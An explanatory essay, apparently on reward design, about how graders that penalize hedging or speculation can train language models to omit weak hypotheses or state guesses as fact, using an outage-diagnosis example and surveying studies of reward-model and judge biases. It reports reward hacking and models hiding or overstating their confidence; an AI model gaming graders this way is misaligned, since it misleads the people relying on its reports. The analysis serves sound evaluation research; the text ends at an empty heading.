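# What explanation graders teach models to leave out

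## What is an explanation grader, and what can a model leave out?

Language models first learn to write from very large collections of text. Developers then train them further using scores. The model answers practice questions, a person or a program rates the answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer that rated well. Answers often include an explanation, such as why a server failed or what a patient's symptoms point to, and part of the rating then depends on that explanation. An explanation grader is a person, a reward model or a prompted language model that scores written explanations, where developers use the scores to train or select models.

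Many graders take off points for speculation. An honest explanation of an unclear event usually contains some, because it includes weak considerations, which are hypotheses, reasons or doubts that the model gives a low but real probability or weight. If a grader penalizes these, a model can score higher by leaving them out or stating them as fact.

### From a score to a habit

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* documents the training loop of a service that the company is now winding down. For each prompt, the system samples several responses from the model, sends each to a grader, and changes the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In the worked example, a model answers questions about the security policy of a fictional company called Copernicus, and half the score comes from an "Explanation text grader". One sample question concerns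 GDPR, the European data-protection law. An answer that confirms compliance and points to the company's documents scores 1.0, and a bare yes scores 0.75. "Copernicus may comply with GDPR but does not provide documentation" scores 0.5, with a note that it is speculative, and a flat denial scores 0.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used training algorithm, compares the responses to one prompt with each other. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula as A = (R − μ) / σ, where R is a response's score and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its group's scores. If a model produced all four GDPR answers, their values of A would be about +1.18, +0.51, −0.17 and −1.52. Training would make both affirmative answers more likely, the tentative one slightly less likely and the denial much less likely.

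Dividing by σ can make a small deduction count as much as a large one. Suppose sixteen responses are alike except that eight mention an unlikely cause and lose 0.02 points for it. Those eight get −1 and the other eight get +1, exactly as they would if the deduction were half a point. Real responses differ in many ways, so other differences will often outweigh a small deduction on any single prompt. But a deduction that recurs on every prompt pushes in the same direction each time.

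In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) show that a few verdicts can change how a model answers questions it never trained on. They trained small models to answer short factual questions or abstain, with 1 point for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know". Among 750 training questions, one model correctly named the capitals of twelve former states, and a strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model refused 98% of the questions about other former-state capitals it had known, such as the capital of Yugoslavia. The researchers confirmed that the twelve verdicts caused this by setting them by hand and changing nothing else. The model refused 5% of the time when all twelve were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected. These were one-line answers, so the result applies to explanations only by analogy. But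 Yue and Vance also found that the form a grader rewards spreads easily. Training with a grader that rewarded length led to longer answers to new questions in all eight runs, and whether an explanation sounds tentative is partly a matter of form.

### Who or what does the grading

In the oldest arrangement, people read two responses and pick the better one. People are too slow to score every response in a long training run, so developers train a reward model on human preferences to give each response a numerical score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the usual method, named after Bradley and Terry, which chooses the scores r so that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). The formula uses only the difference in scores and leaves out the raters' reasons. If raters tended to choose the more confident of two equally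 good explanations, the reward model will give confident explanations higher scores, even if no one intended it. Changing the training algorithm does not avoid this problem, since, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, all the common ones can take their scores from a learned reward model.

A model judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare responses, often with a rubric, a written list of criteria with points attached. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) divides the total weight of the criteria a response passes by the total positive weight available, with weights of 5, 3 and 1 for critical, major and minor criteria. The rubric's wording can strongly affect the score, and *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) treats one judge with two rubrics as two different evaluators. In its example, a shop allows 30 days for returning electronics,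 but a judge given a vague rubric that asks for a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer may give high marks to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day window.

Training also magnifies any preference built into a judge's scores. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or particular words, to an ordinary judge's score. In six of eight settings, the model learned to earn the bonus while the ordinary score stalled or fell, starting between step 68 and step 478. A judge's slight penalty for "perhaps" is the same kind of preference, and it need not reflect quality.

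Automatic claim checkers split a text into separate claims and judge each one. In *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026), a verifier model gives every claim in a mathematical answer a confidence between 0 and 1. Such checkers can measure claim precision, the share of a text's claims that the checker finds supported, and claim recall, the share of the relevant true claims that the text includes. A text can have high precision while saying almost nothing. In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026), locally run models explained incidents, and the author rated 50 of the explanations by hand. One small model, llama3.2, made no unsupported claims in its ten explanations, but eight of them only restated the definition of the cause and used none of the evidence. This was a small test, with ten explanations from that model and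 one rater.

### Why designers penalize speculation

The most serious worry is that a model can invent a plausible cause for an event it can't explain, and readers may act on it. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026) therefore uses a judge to check explanations of unusual personal sensor readings for any cause or trigger that the evidence doesn't support. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), annotators check each hypothesis in a model's diagnosis of an outage and record a failure when the proposed mechanism is unsupported or implausible.

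Padding is a more ordinary complaint. *Beyond Recall* (2026), which tests how well models predict individual people's responses, notes that phrases like "There may be cases where..." lengthen a response and add no predictive content. In *Before the Action* (2026), Zhong, Jiang and colleagues compare models on the hypotheses they propose from inconclusive evidence. They tell their judge that extra length from "speculative elaboration or hedging is a weakness" and that a few well-grounded hypotheses are better than many loose ones. They also tell it to rank a strong claim with weak evidence below a moderate claim with strong evidence, so the instructions do not simply favour boldness.

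Other caveats are compatible with any outcome. In one real incident from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a collection of cloud failures, a configuration change in a load balancer had made a file-upload service unreachable. A model blamed the upload function, "likely due to an issue with the backend service, API, or database". That list covers most of what can go wrong with a file upload, so it doesn't help an engineer decide where to look. Tkachenko and colleagues guard against a related problem, rubric criteria that an evasive response can pass. In their pruning prompt, they object to the criterion "Labels any assumed values as assumptions" as a reward for hedging, and propose one that asks the response to state the value and use it consistently. Their concern is reasonable, but a response could satisfy the replacement without telling the reader that the value was a guess.

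A grader can still reward an answer for expressing uncertainty. In the Copernicus example, the policy covers encryption of stored data but doesn't mention data in transit. The answer requesting a review of that point gets 1.0, while the one that confidently claims encryption for both gets 0.5. A medical rubric in *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) gives 7 points for discussing trials of saffron for depression "while preserving uncertainty about treatment effects", and deducts 10 for declaring saffron tea as effective as other antidepressants.

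### One outage, four reports

Suppose a company's servers begin returning errors shortly after a configuration change, and one disk logs read errors in the same hour. A model reads the logs and estimates a 70% probability that a bad configuration caused the server errors, 20% that a failing disk did, and 10% that the cause was something else. It could report these estimates in at least four ways.

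| Report | Wording | Names the disk | Shows doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | A bad configuration is the most likely cause (70%). A failing disk is possible (20%), and there is a 10% chance of something else. | Yes | Yes, with amounts |
| Vague | A bad configuration may have caused the outage, though other factors cannot be excluded. | No | Yes, without amounts |
| Single-cause | A bad configuration is the most likely cause (70%). | No | Yes, with an amount |
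| Flat | A bad configuration caused the outage. | No | No |

An engineer with any of these reports will probably undo the configuration change. If the errors continue, an engineer with the full report knows what to inspect next, while one with any of the others has to start again.

In root cause analysis, stopping at the leading suspect can mean missing the component at fault. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) reports that the faulty component had the highest anomaly score in only 8% of incident windows, although it was among the candidates in 99%. An anomaly score measures how unusual a component's readings are, which is cruder than a considered probability, so a model's second choice may be right much less often than these figures suggest.

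Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often statements made with that confidence are true. If the model's numbers are good, then over a hundred outages like this one the configuration will be at fault in about seventy. The full report and the single-cause report are equally well calibrated about the configuration, so a calibration test on the leading cause will not notice that the disk has gone missing. The flat report will be wrong about thirty times, with no warning. (Rewards that make honest probabilities the best strategy, called proper scoring rules, apply only once a report contains probabilities.)

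The model could also abstain, for example by saying "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling models how confident they must be before they answer. With a threshold of 75%, a model that could offer only one cause should abstain here, and the engineer would learn nothing about the configuration either.

A hedge is wording that marks a statement as uncertain, such as "perhaps" or "I am not sure". *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) traces the idea to the linguists George Lakoff and Bruce Fraser. Fraser held that hedges let speakers show how committed they are to a statement. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) collects looser examples from model answers, such as "sounds familiar". Some researchers use the word more broadly, as in *Jagged Judges* (2026), whose five-step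 hedging scale counts opposing arguments as well as statements of uncertainty. By that definition the failing disk is a hedge, and a grader told to mark down hedging would mark down the full report for naming an alternative that the single-cause report leaves out. It seems better to use "hedge" only for phrasing and to call the disk a weak consideration.

### Three different losses

Suppose the model wrote the full report before training and writes the flat one afterward. A reader can't tell from the text alone what changed in the model. It may have stopped saying that it is unsure, stopped naming the disk, or stopped considering the disk at all. Retraining the model to state its confidence might fix the first problem, but it would not help if the model no longer considers the disk.

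Asking the model for the probability that the configuration was at fault can help show whether its doubt has disappeared only from the wording. An answer near 70% means that the model kept its estimate but left the doubt out of its report. An answer near 95% on the same logs means either that the estimate itself has changed or that the model has learned to overstate its confidence wherever it is asked, and one question can't distinguish between the two. There is some reason to think that being unsure and saying so are different things inside a model. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that training a model to state its confidence after reasoning sharpened a confidence-related structure that the model already had.

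The natural test for the missing disk is to ask the model what else could have caused the outage. If it names the disk and gives it roughly 20%, the omission was a reporting failure, meaning the model left out something it can produce correctly when asked directly. Similarly, when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", their trained model answered correctly for 94% of the capitals it had been refusing, so that information was still in the model. If an open question doesn't elicit the missing cause, asking the model to rank a list of candidates may work better. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) cites work in which ranking and other probes recovered facts that ordinary questioning missed.

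It is harder to tell whether the model still considers the disk, because a model that names the disk when asked may have considered it earlier without saying so, or may have thought of it only because of the question. Evidence has to come from what the model does before anyone asks, such as mentioning the read errors in its written reasoning or requesting the disk's health record when it can. The model's silence is also weak evidence that it isn't considering the disk. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) examined facts that models had failed to produce in any of 128 attempts, found that the models could produce some of them after further training, and concludes that the knowledge had been there all along.

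So to show convincingly that training stopped the model from considering the disk, an experimenter needs to give it the same outages before and after training. The model should bring up the disk unprompted before training and fail to bring it up afterwards under several kinds of questioning. The test before training also matters because the model might have omitted the disk before any grader scored it. Zhong and colleagues observe that people who write up investigations often leave their intermediate hypotheses out of the final document, and a model that learned from such documents might do the same.

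## When does leaving out a weak consideration raise the score?

In the outage example, the model gives a failing disk a 20% chance of having caused the server errors. Mentioning the disk can raise or lower the model's score, depending on how many points the grader gives for a right claim and takes off for a wrong one.

### A fixed deduction for each wrong claim

Suppose the grader compares a report with the confirmed cause of the outage. It adds G points for each suspected cause that turns out to be right and takes off L points for each one that turns out to be wrong. A cause that the report doesn't mention scores 0. If a claim has probability p of being right, including it changes the score on average by

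pG − (1 − p)L.

Naming a cause raises the average score only if p is greater than L / (G + L), the inclusion threshold. With G = L = 1, the threshold is 50%. Naming the disk, at 20%, then earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so the model scores higher by leaving it out. Naming the bad configuration, at 70%, earns 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 on average, so the model scores higher by including it.

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold for deciding which steps of a model's reasoning should reach its final answer. *LLMs can learn self-restraint through iterative self-reflection* (Piché, Milios and colleagues, 2024) starts with the threshold and derives the penalty from it. A true claim earns 1 point and a false one loses ρ / (1 − ρ) points, where ρ is the accuracy below which the model should stay silent. If ρ is 80%, a false claim loses 4 points. *Evaluating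 large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) applies the arithmetic to whole answers, where the alternative is to say "I don't know".

Some developers use a threshold on purpose. In the *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) method, a model gives each claim a confidence score, the system drops claims below a chosen level, and the final text shows the score beside each remaining claim. With a level of 50%, the outage report would include the configuration at 70% and omit the disk. That seems a waste, because readers could have used a 20% label to judge how seriously to take the disk.

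When a grader deducts almost nothing for wrong claims, the threshold for including a claim falls to about zero, and the model has a reason to include everything. *CoRe* (2026) describes a model that rewrites search queries for a video service. Naming extra things the searcher might have meant raised the positive part of the reward more than the negative part, so the model learned to append clauses that mentioned several of them. The developers then added a length penalty. So training doesn't always push models towards saying less, and a grader with no deductions is likely to encourage padding.

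### Scoring by claim precision

When a grader scores claim precision, there is no fixed threshold below which leaving out a claim raises the score. A report with eight claims, each 95% likely to pass the check, has an expected precision of 0.95. Adding a ninth claim with a 30% chance of passing lowers that to (8 × 0.95 + 0.30) / 9, or about 0.88. The drop is the same whether the ninth claim is trivial or would have saved an engineer a night's work.

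Adding a claim raises the average only if the claim is more certain than the average of those already there. In this report, even a 90% claim lowers the score slightly, to 0.944. Cutting the weakest claim also raises the average that the remaining claims have to beat. With four claims at 99%, 95%, 90% and 80%, the average is 91%, and removing the weakest one each time raises it to about 94.7%, then 97%, then 99%. Piché and colleagues point out that one true claim scores as well as a thousand. The highest-scoring report under this rule is the single statement the model is most certain of, perhaps that the servers returned errors.

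A small change to the formula removes the reason to shrink that far. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) divides the number of supported claims by the total plus one. One certain claim then scores 0.5 and nine score 0.9, so each added certain claim raises the score. This may partly explain why the paper's model, trained on this measure alone, went from 23.5 supported claims per answer to 30.0. The change does little for weak considerations, though. The eight claims at 95% now score 0.84, and adding the one at 30% still lowers the score to 0.79.

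### A further deduction for tentative wording

Suppose again that G = L = 1, but the grader also deducts 0.2 for tentative wording. It otherwise scores "a failing disk may have caused the outage" the same as "a failing disk caused the outage". The average scores are then as follows.

| Claim | State it flatly | Hedge it | Leave it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad configuration (70%) | +0.4 | +0.2 | 0 |
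| Failing disk (20%) | −0.6 | −0.8 | 0 |

The hedged version always scores 0.2 less than the flat one, so it is never the best choice, whatever the probability. The model scores highest by stating everything above 50% as fact and leaving out the rest, which produces the flat report. Suppose the grader also counts a stated probability as tentative wording and scores only the causes that a report names. The flat report then averages 0.4, the vague and single-cause reports average 0.2 each, and the full report, which would have helped the engineer most, averages −0.6.

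A milder rule may not help. Suppose a hedge halves both the credit for being right and the deduction for being wrong. The hedged configuration claim then earns +0.2 and the hedged disk claim −0.3, so each still scores between stating the claim without a hedge and leaving it out. Hedging can be the best choice at some probability only if it reduces the deduction by a larger share than the credit, as it does under some scores designed to reward disclosure.

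*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a model to describe images and includes a real deduction of this kind. The system counts phrases such as "possibly" and "might be", allows one for every 90 words, and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each one beyond that. With the deduction, the trained model used 0.89 such phrases per 100 words, just under the allowance of about 1.1, compared with 1.75 without it. The average number of missing facts per image also rose from 0.76 to 0.80, while false claims fell from 1.60 to 1.52. Both changes would be expected if the model dropped some claims that it could no longer hedge, but they are small enough, on 160 images, to be chance. Hedging is also harder to justify in a caption than in a diagnosis, since much of what a caption describes is plainly visible.

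### A way out through vagueness

The model's fourth option is to make a broader claim. "Either the configuration or the disk caused the outage" has a 90% chance of being right, so with G = L = 1 its expected score is +0.8, twice that of blaming the configuration alone. This claim mentions the disk but doesn't say that the configuration is much more likely. "Something in the system failed" would score nearly a full point, but it is useless. A grader that gives every true claim the same score therefore rewards vagueness, and getting specific answers requires penalizing vague ones. The judge in *ClaimDiff-RL*, for example, counts "A or B" as an error when the image clearly shows which is right.

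Piché and colleagues saw their models leave out detail in this way. Before training, one model dated the Battle of Delaware Bay to 29–30 May 1652 and placed it in the Anglo-Dutch Wars. After training, it wrote only that British and American forces fought the battle during the American Revolutionary War, which is less detailed but more accurate. In most of their tests, models trained to optimize the score became vaguer than the examples they were trained on, which suggests that optimizing the score caused the vagueness.

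Making a doubtful claim less specific can be a good compromise between keeping it and deleting it. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) compares deleting doubtful claims with restating them more broadly, using drafts that contained 11,705 claims. Deletion raised precision from 0.923 to 0.988, and restatement raised it to 0.987. Restatement scored slightly higher on a combined measure of usefulness, 0.913 against 0.902, because it kept some of the information that deletion removed. But restatement works best for details such as dates, which have a natural broader version. Restating "a failing disk" as "a hardware fault" would send the engineer to check far more equipment.

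### Moving the threshold

One way to get the model to mention the disk is to raise G. The odds against the disk are 4 to 1, so G must be more than four times L. For a cause with a 5% chance, G would have to be more than nineteen times L. Graders could reserve such large credits for important points, as the rubrics from Tkachenko and colleagues give critical criteria more weight. If correctly naming a failing disk earned 5 points and a wrong suspicion lost 1, the threshold would be 1/6, or about 17%, and mentioning the disk would earn 0.2 points on average.

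A deduction for omissions has the same effect as a larger G. The judge in *ClaimDiff-RL* classifies false claims as the most severe errors and missing details as the second most severe. If the deduction is w₃ for a false claim and w₂ for an omission, including a detail raises the expected score when p is greater than w₃ / (w₂ + w₃). This formula simplifies the full reward, but it allows a rough comparison with the three sets of weights that the developers tried.

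| Cost of an omission | Cost of a false claim | Threshold | False claims per image | Missing facts per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1.25 | 1.6 | 56% | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 57% | 1.32 | 0.92 |

As the threshold rises, the captions contain fewer false claims and omit more facts, as the formula predicts. But the last step is larger than a one-point change in the threshold would suggest, so the weights probably had another effect that the formula doesn't include.

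Credit for claim recall also lowers the threshold. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) uses a common measure, F1, that combines precision with recall up to some target number of claims, K. If a text makes T claims and S of them are supported, then until S reaches K the formula simplifies to

F1 = 2S / (T + K).

Adding a claim raises F1 on average if p is greater than S / (T + K), which is half the current F1. For the report with eight claims at 95% and K = 20, the threshold is 7.6 / 28, or about 27%. Adding the 30% claim therefore raises F1 even though it lowered precision, while adding the disk, at 20%, still lowers the score. Once S reaches K, further claims don't increase recall, so a new claim again needs a higher probability than the average to raise the score.

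This kind of recall credit doesn't favour important claims, because every supported claim counts the same. A model could reach K with safe facts such as the time of the first error. K is also hard to choose, because *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* notes that it is usually impossible to list every claim an ideal answer should contain. To give credit for the disk in particular, someone would have to decide in advance which causes were worth raising.

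Even a large G can lose its effect in training, because GRPO can make large and small score differences count equally. Suppose the reports on one outage differ only in whether they mention the disk. If, over many similar outages, mentioning the disk raises the score 20% of the time and lowers it 80% of the time, training discourages it whether G is 1 or 100. In this simple case the threshold is 50% for any G and L. Other differences between the reports will weaken this equalizing of score differences. The version of GRPO that Chen and colleagues used avoids this by subtracting the group's average score without dividing by the standard deviation.

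### Do real models and graders fit the argument?

The argument assumes that the model can estimate p, but the estimates can be fairly rough. Luo and colleagues show that if every estimate is within ε of the true probability, the model loses at most (G + L)ε per claim, because it can misjudge only claims whose true probability is within ε of the threshold. With G = L = 1 and errors of up to ten percentage points, the loss is at most 0.2 points per claim, and the model would still leave out the disk.

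Larger errors can lead a model to include too much or leave out too much. Kalai and colleagues told four leading models of late 2025 that abstaining would earn 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer, which creates the same incentive as taking off 3 or 9 points for a wrong one. All four guessed so often that they would have scored higher by never answering. An overconfident model like these will include claims it should leave out, but a model that can't tell which doubtful claims are well supported may drop them all. Suppose alternative causes are right 30% of the time on average, but those with direct support in the logs are right 60% of the time. A model that can recognize the supported ones should keep them, but one that can't will learn that alternatives usually lose points.

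The argument also assumes that training finds the highest-scoring behaviour. Models don't reliably act on their own estimates without such training. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) compares models' decisions to answer or abstain with the best decisions given their stated confidence, and finds that they often differ when penalties are high. Telling the models to take their uncertainty into account made almost no difference.

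Training helps, but it can teach a less precise rule than the formula. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained one model on mathematics problems with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10, and stated the penalty in each prompt. The model said "I don't know" more often at higher penalties, but the rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across models that each trained on a single penalty. A model trained only on the average penalty, 3.6, did slightly better than the one trained on all five. If an explanation grader is strict about speculation in some tasks and lenient in others, a model may similarly learn one intermediate level of caution and apply it to every task.

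Graders make mistakes too. Three experts checked about 300 of the claim-level judgments used to evaluate *ClaimDiff-RL* and agreed with 87% of them. Suppose a grader is wrong 13% of the time, equally often on true and false claims. With a threshold of 50%, its mistakes shrink the average gains and losses but never reverse them. With a higher threshold, they can change which claims are worth making. A claim that is 80% likely to be true has only a 72% chance of passing, so a model facing a 75% threshold should leave it out. If the threshold is 90%, as it is when L is nine times G, even a claim that is certain to be true isn't worth making, because it passes only 87% of the time.

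Credit for completeness may be even noisier. In the same project, two model judges counted false claims and missing facts in the same captions. Their counts correlated at 0.54 for false claims but only 0.33 for missing facts. If this holds for explanations, a model will get a clearer signal about what to leave out than about what to add.

Perhaps the most important assumption in the calculations above is that a suspected cause counts as wrong if something else turns out to be at fault. The full report lists a failing disk only as a possibility, which the read errors in the log support. A grader that checked whether the evidence justified the suspicion could accept it every time. The relevant p would then be close to 1, and leaving out the disk would not raise the score. So the incentive to leave out a suspicion is strongest when graders judge it by how things turned out, or treat every unconfirmed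 cause as unsupported.

### What later evidence should show

If the argument is right, a model trained with a deduction for tentative wording should state likely claims without hedges and leave out unlikely ones. Fewer hedges alone would be only weak support, because a model that had merely learned a plainer style would also hedge less.

If graders deduct more for unsupported claims, models should make fewer or vaguer claims, and a higher share of those claims should be true. If graders give more credit for important points, models should restore some of the missing claims, as long as training preserves the size of the credit. If the claims stay missing, something besides the score is probably also keeping them out.

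The model should also be able to supply many of the missing claims when asked directly. A grader that scores only the final report rewards leaving out the disk, but has no obvious effect on whether the model considers it. If models were found to stop considering such possibilities, there would need to be another explanation, such as a grader that also scores the written reasoning.

The model's omissions should show how closely training follows the formula. A model that judges each case well will drop the 20% alternatives and keep the 60% ones, rather than dropping both out of a general habit.

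## Do graders mark down expressed uncertainty, and do models learn to express less?

Some graders are designed to deduct points for hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* does this for image captions. Other graders may penalize hedging without being told to, because a reward model learns patterns in people's choices and a model judge has habits from its own training. Researchers can check for a hidden penalty by comparing a grader's scores for the same answer with and without a hedge. It is harder to show that the penalty then teaches a model to hedge less, because training changes many things about a model at once.

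### Reward models and the people they learn from

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, ran an early test of this kind on an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They paired questions about national capitals with responses in 30 phrasings common in model answers. Plain responses scored 4.03 on average. Responses with a certainty marker, such as "I'm certain it's", scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86. The reward model therefore marked down any comment on confidence, and marked down doubt much more than certainty.

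To find the source, Zhou and colleagues searched four sets of preference data used to train this reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Certainty markers were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with certainty markers. So the data show a small bias against hedges and no bias in favour of certainty markers.

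This is only a correlation. Writers tend to hedge when they are unsure, so the hedged texts may have lost because more of them were wrong or unhelpful. Raters could also favor confident text because they miss its errors, even if they don't dislike hedges. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which people noticed fewer factual errors in more assertive text, including when the researchers varied the assertiveness themselves.

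The reward model's preference looks far stronger than the raters'. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 5.89 points between plain and hedged responses means a person would choose the plain one about 99.7% of the time. The two measurements aren't directly comparable, because the raters compared texts that differed in many ways, while the test responses differed in only a few words. Still, nothing in the preference data suggests that people prefer plain responses nearly this strongly, and the reward model may have exaggerated the preference it learned.

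Newer reward models have the same problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) retested the OpenAssistant model alongside four recent ones. They wrote each answer in two forms, "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X", and measured how often each reward model scored a right answer above a wrong one. Hedging the right answer lowered this rate by 22.6 percentage points on average. The rate fell by 9.4 points for the OpenAssistant model and by 22.6 to 30.6 points for the recent ones. The older model had less accuracy to lose, though, as it did no better than chance on a related set of mathematics problems.

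In Fein and colleagues' ideal ranking, a reward model puts a direct right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. One of the recent models, which led a public ranking of reward models at the time, scored a hedged right answer above a direct wrong one 26.5% of the time on grade-school mathematics questions. It scored a wrong answer higher with a hedge than without one 0.7% of the time, so expressing doubt lowered the score even when the doubt was justified. The penalty varied by model and subject. On one set of questions, another of the recent models scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time.

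These tests change the wording but not the answer, so they show that the added phrase itself lowers the score. The phrase also makes the response longer, though, and some reward models give longer responses lower scores. An earlier experiment in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) largely avoids this problem. It added a line stating the model's confidence to identical responses, with a random number from 0 to 3 or from 7 to 10. The reward models consistently gave higher scores to the versions with the higher number, for both good and bad responses.

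A reward model's penalty for hedging seems to be fairly separate from its other judgments. Fein and colleagues averaged a model's internal activations over hedged answers and subtracted the average for direct ones, which gave them a direction that represents hedging. When they removed this direction before scoring, hedging a right answer lowered accuracy by at most 1.8 points, and average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. On questions from 57 academic and professional subjects, the top-ranked model had originally scored the direct version of a right answer above the hedged one about 99% of the time, whether or not it could identify the right answer itself. After the change, it did so 65% of the time when it could identify the answer and 34% of the time when it couldn't. The model apparently had some information about its own uncertainty, but the penalty for hedging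 had masked it.

### Model judges

A model can be used as a judge without collecting preference data for it, but most judges are chat models that have already been through preference training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, built the EMBER benchmark to test how such judges respond to hedges. Its first part contains 2,000 answers to factual questions, each with a reference answer and a human verdict of right or wrong. GPT-4o added hedges and certainty markers to the answers, using the phrases that Zhou and colleagues had found most often in model outputs, and people checked the results. The judge sees one answer at a time and decides whether it is correct.

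The second part has 823 items and tests pairwise grading. The judge reads an instruction with one correct and one incorrect response, and has to pick the correct one. Each response can contain a hedge, a certainty marker or neither, which gives nine combinations. Lee and colleagues ran each comparison twice with the responses in opposite orders, because judges often favour a response for its position.

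The table shows how five judges did when the correct answer was plain and when it contained a hedge. The single-answer figures are for answers that GPT-4 wrote. In the pairs, the incorrect answer was always plain.

| Judge | Accepts a right answer, plain | Accepts a right answer, hedged | Picks the right response, plain | Picks the right response, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
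| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

Hedges generally affected larger judges less, but GPT-4o still rejected about a quarter of the correct answers that contained them. GPT-4-turbo was the exception when grading single answers, accepting slightly more correct ones when they were hedged, but it lost accuracy like the others when comparing pairs of answers. Certainty markers had a much smaller effect, lowering GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 92.7% to 91.2%.

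Hedges moved GPT-4o's verdicts towards "incorrect" whether or not the answer was right, rather than simply making them less accurate. It correctly rejected 82.1% of wrong answers when they were plain and 88.6% when they were hedged. The effect could be large enough to reverse a comparison between models. With Llama-3-70B as judge, Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after they added hedges to GPT-4o's responses.

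Human graders hardly reacted to hedging. Nine people judged 100 of the factual answers, with three people judging each version. They agreed with the recorded verdicts 87.3% of the time for plain answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. This is compatible with the bias that Zhou and colleagues found in preference data, because graders can ignore tone when they check an answer against a reference but may treat it as part of quality when they choose the better of two texts.

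A written explanation often has no reference answer to check against. Job interviews are closer to this situation, and *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had model judges score confident and hedged versions of interview answers. Every judge scored the hedged versions lower, with an overall average of 2.610 against 3.276 for the confident ones. Some of that difference might be defensible in hiring, since confidence can matter in a job. It is much harder to defend for a report on a server outage, where an engineer needs to know how far to trust the diagnosis.

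### A penalty that disappeared

Datta and Baitalik (2026) provide the most useful check on these results, which they expected to confirm. In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, they tested whether judges penalize hedges in several languages. Their pilot used five questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 19 of the 20 assertive correct answers (95%) but only 12 of the 20 hedged ones (60%).

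When the researchers read through the errors, they found that some of the hedged sentences, especially in Hindi, were so unnatural or ambiguous that the judge could plausibly have misread them. They rewrote the sentences in simpler language, added automatic checks and expanded the test to 320 questions. In the final version, the judge accepted 99.84% of assertive right answers and 99.92% of hedged ones. Because the test was also larger, the rewriting may not explain the entire change, but the pilot clearly overstated how much this judge penalizes well-formed hedges.

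The preference persisted in pairwise grading. When both answers were right, the judge chose the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases and called the other four ties. It was able to declare ties more often, and did so for 1,134 of the 1,280 pairs in which both answers were wrong. A hedged right answer beat an assertive wrong one in 1,277 of 1,280 pairs. Datta and Baitalik conclude that the judge uses assertiveness as a tie-breaker, but deny that this shows a universal bias against hedging. They used one judge and one prompt, and a short assertive answer also looks more like the reference answer given to the judge.

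Datta and Baitalik's results may differ from EMBER's partly because they used mild hedges, such as "I think" and "probably". EMBER includes "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a strict judge could reasonably take as a failure to answer. A grader might therefore accept "a bad configuration probably caused the outage" and reject the same diagnosis after a long disclaimer. Zhou and colleagues' average for hedged responses may also hide large differences between phrases.

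A preference that only breaks ties can still matter a great deal in training. If GPT-4o-mini graded short answers one at a time as right or wrong, a model would gain almost nothing by dropping its hedges, but if the same judge compared answers in pairs, the model would gain whenever both were right. Both answers are right more often as the model gets stronger, so style could decide a growing share of comparisons even if the judge always put correctness first.

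### Models before and after preference training

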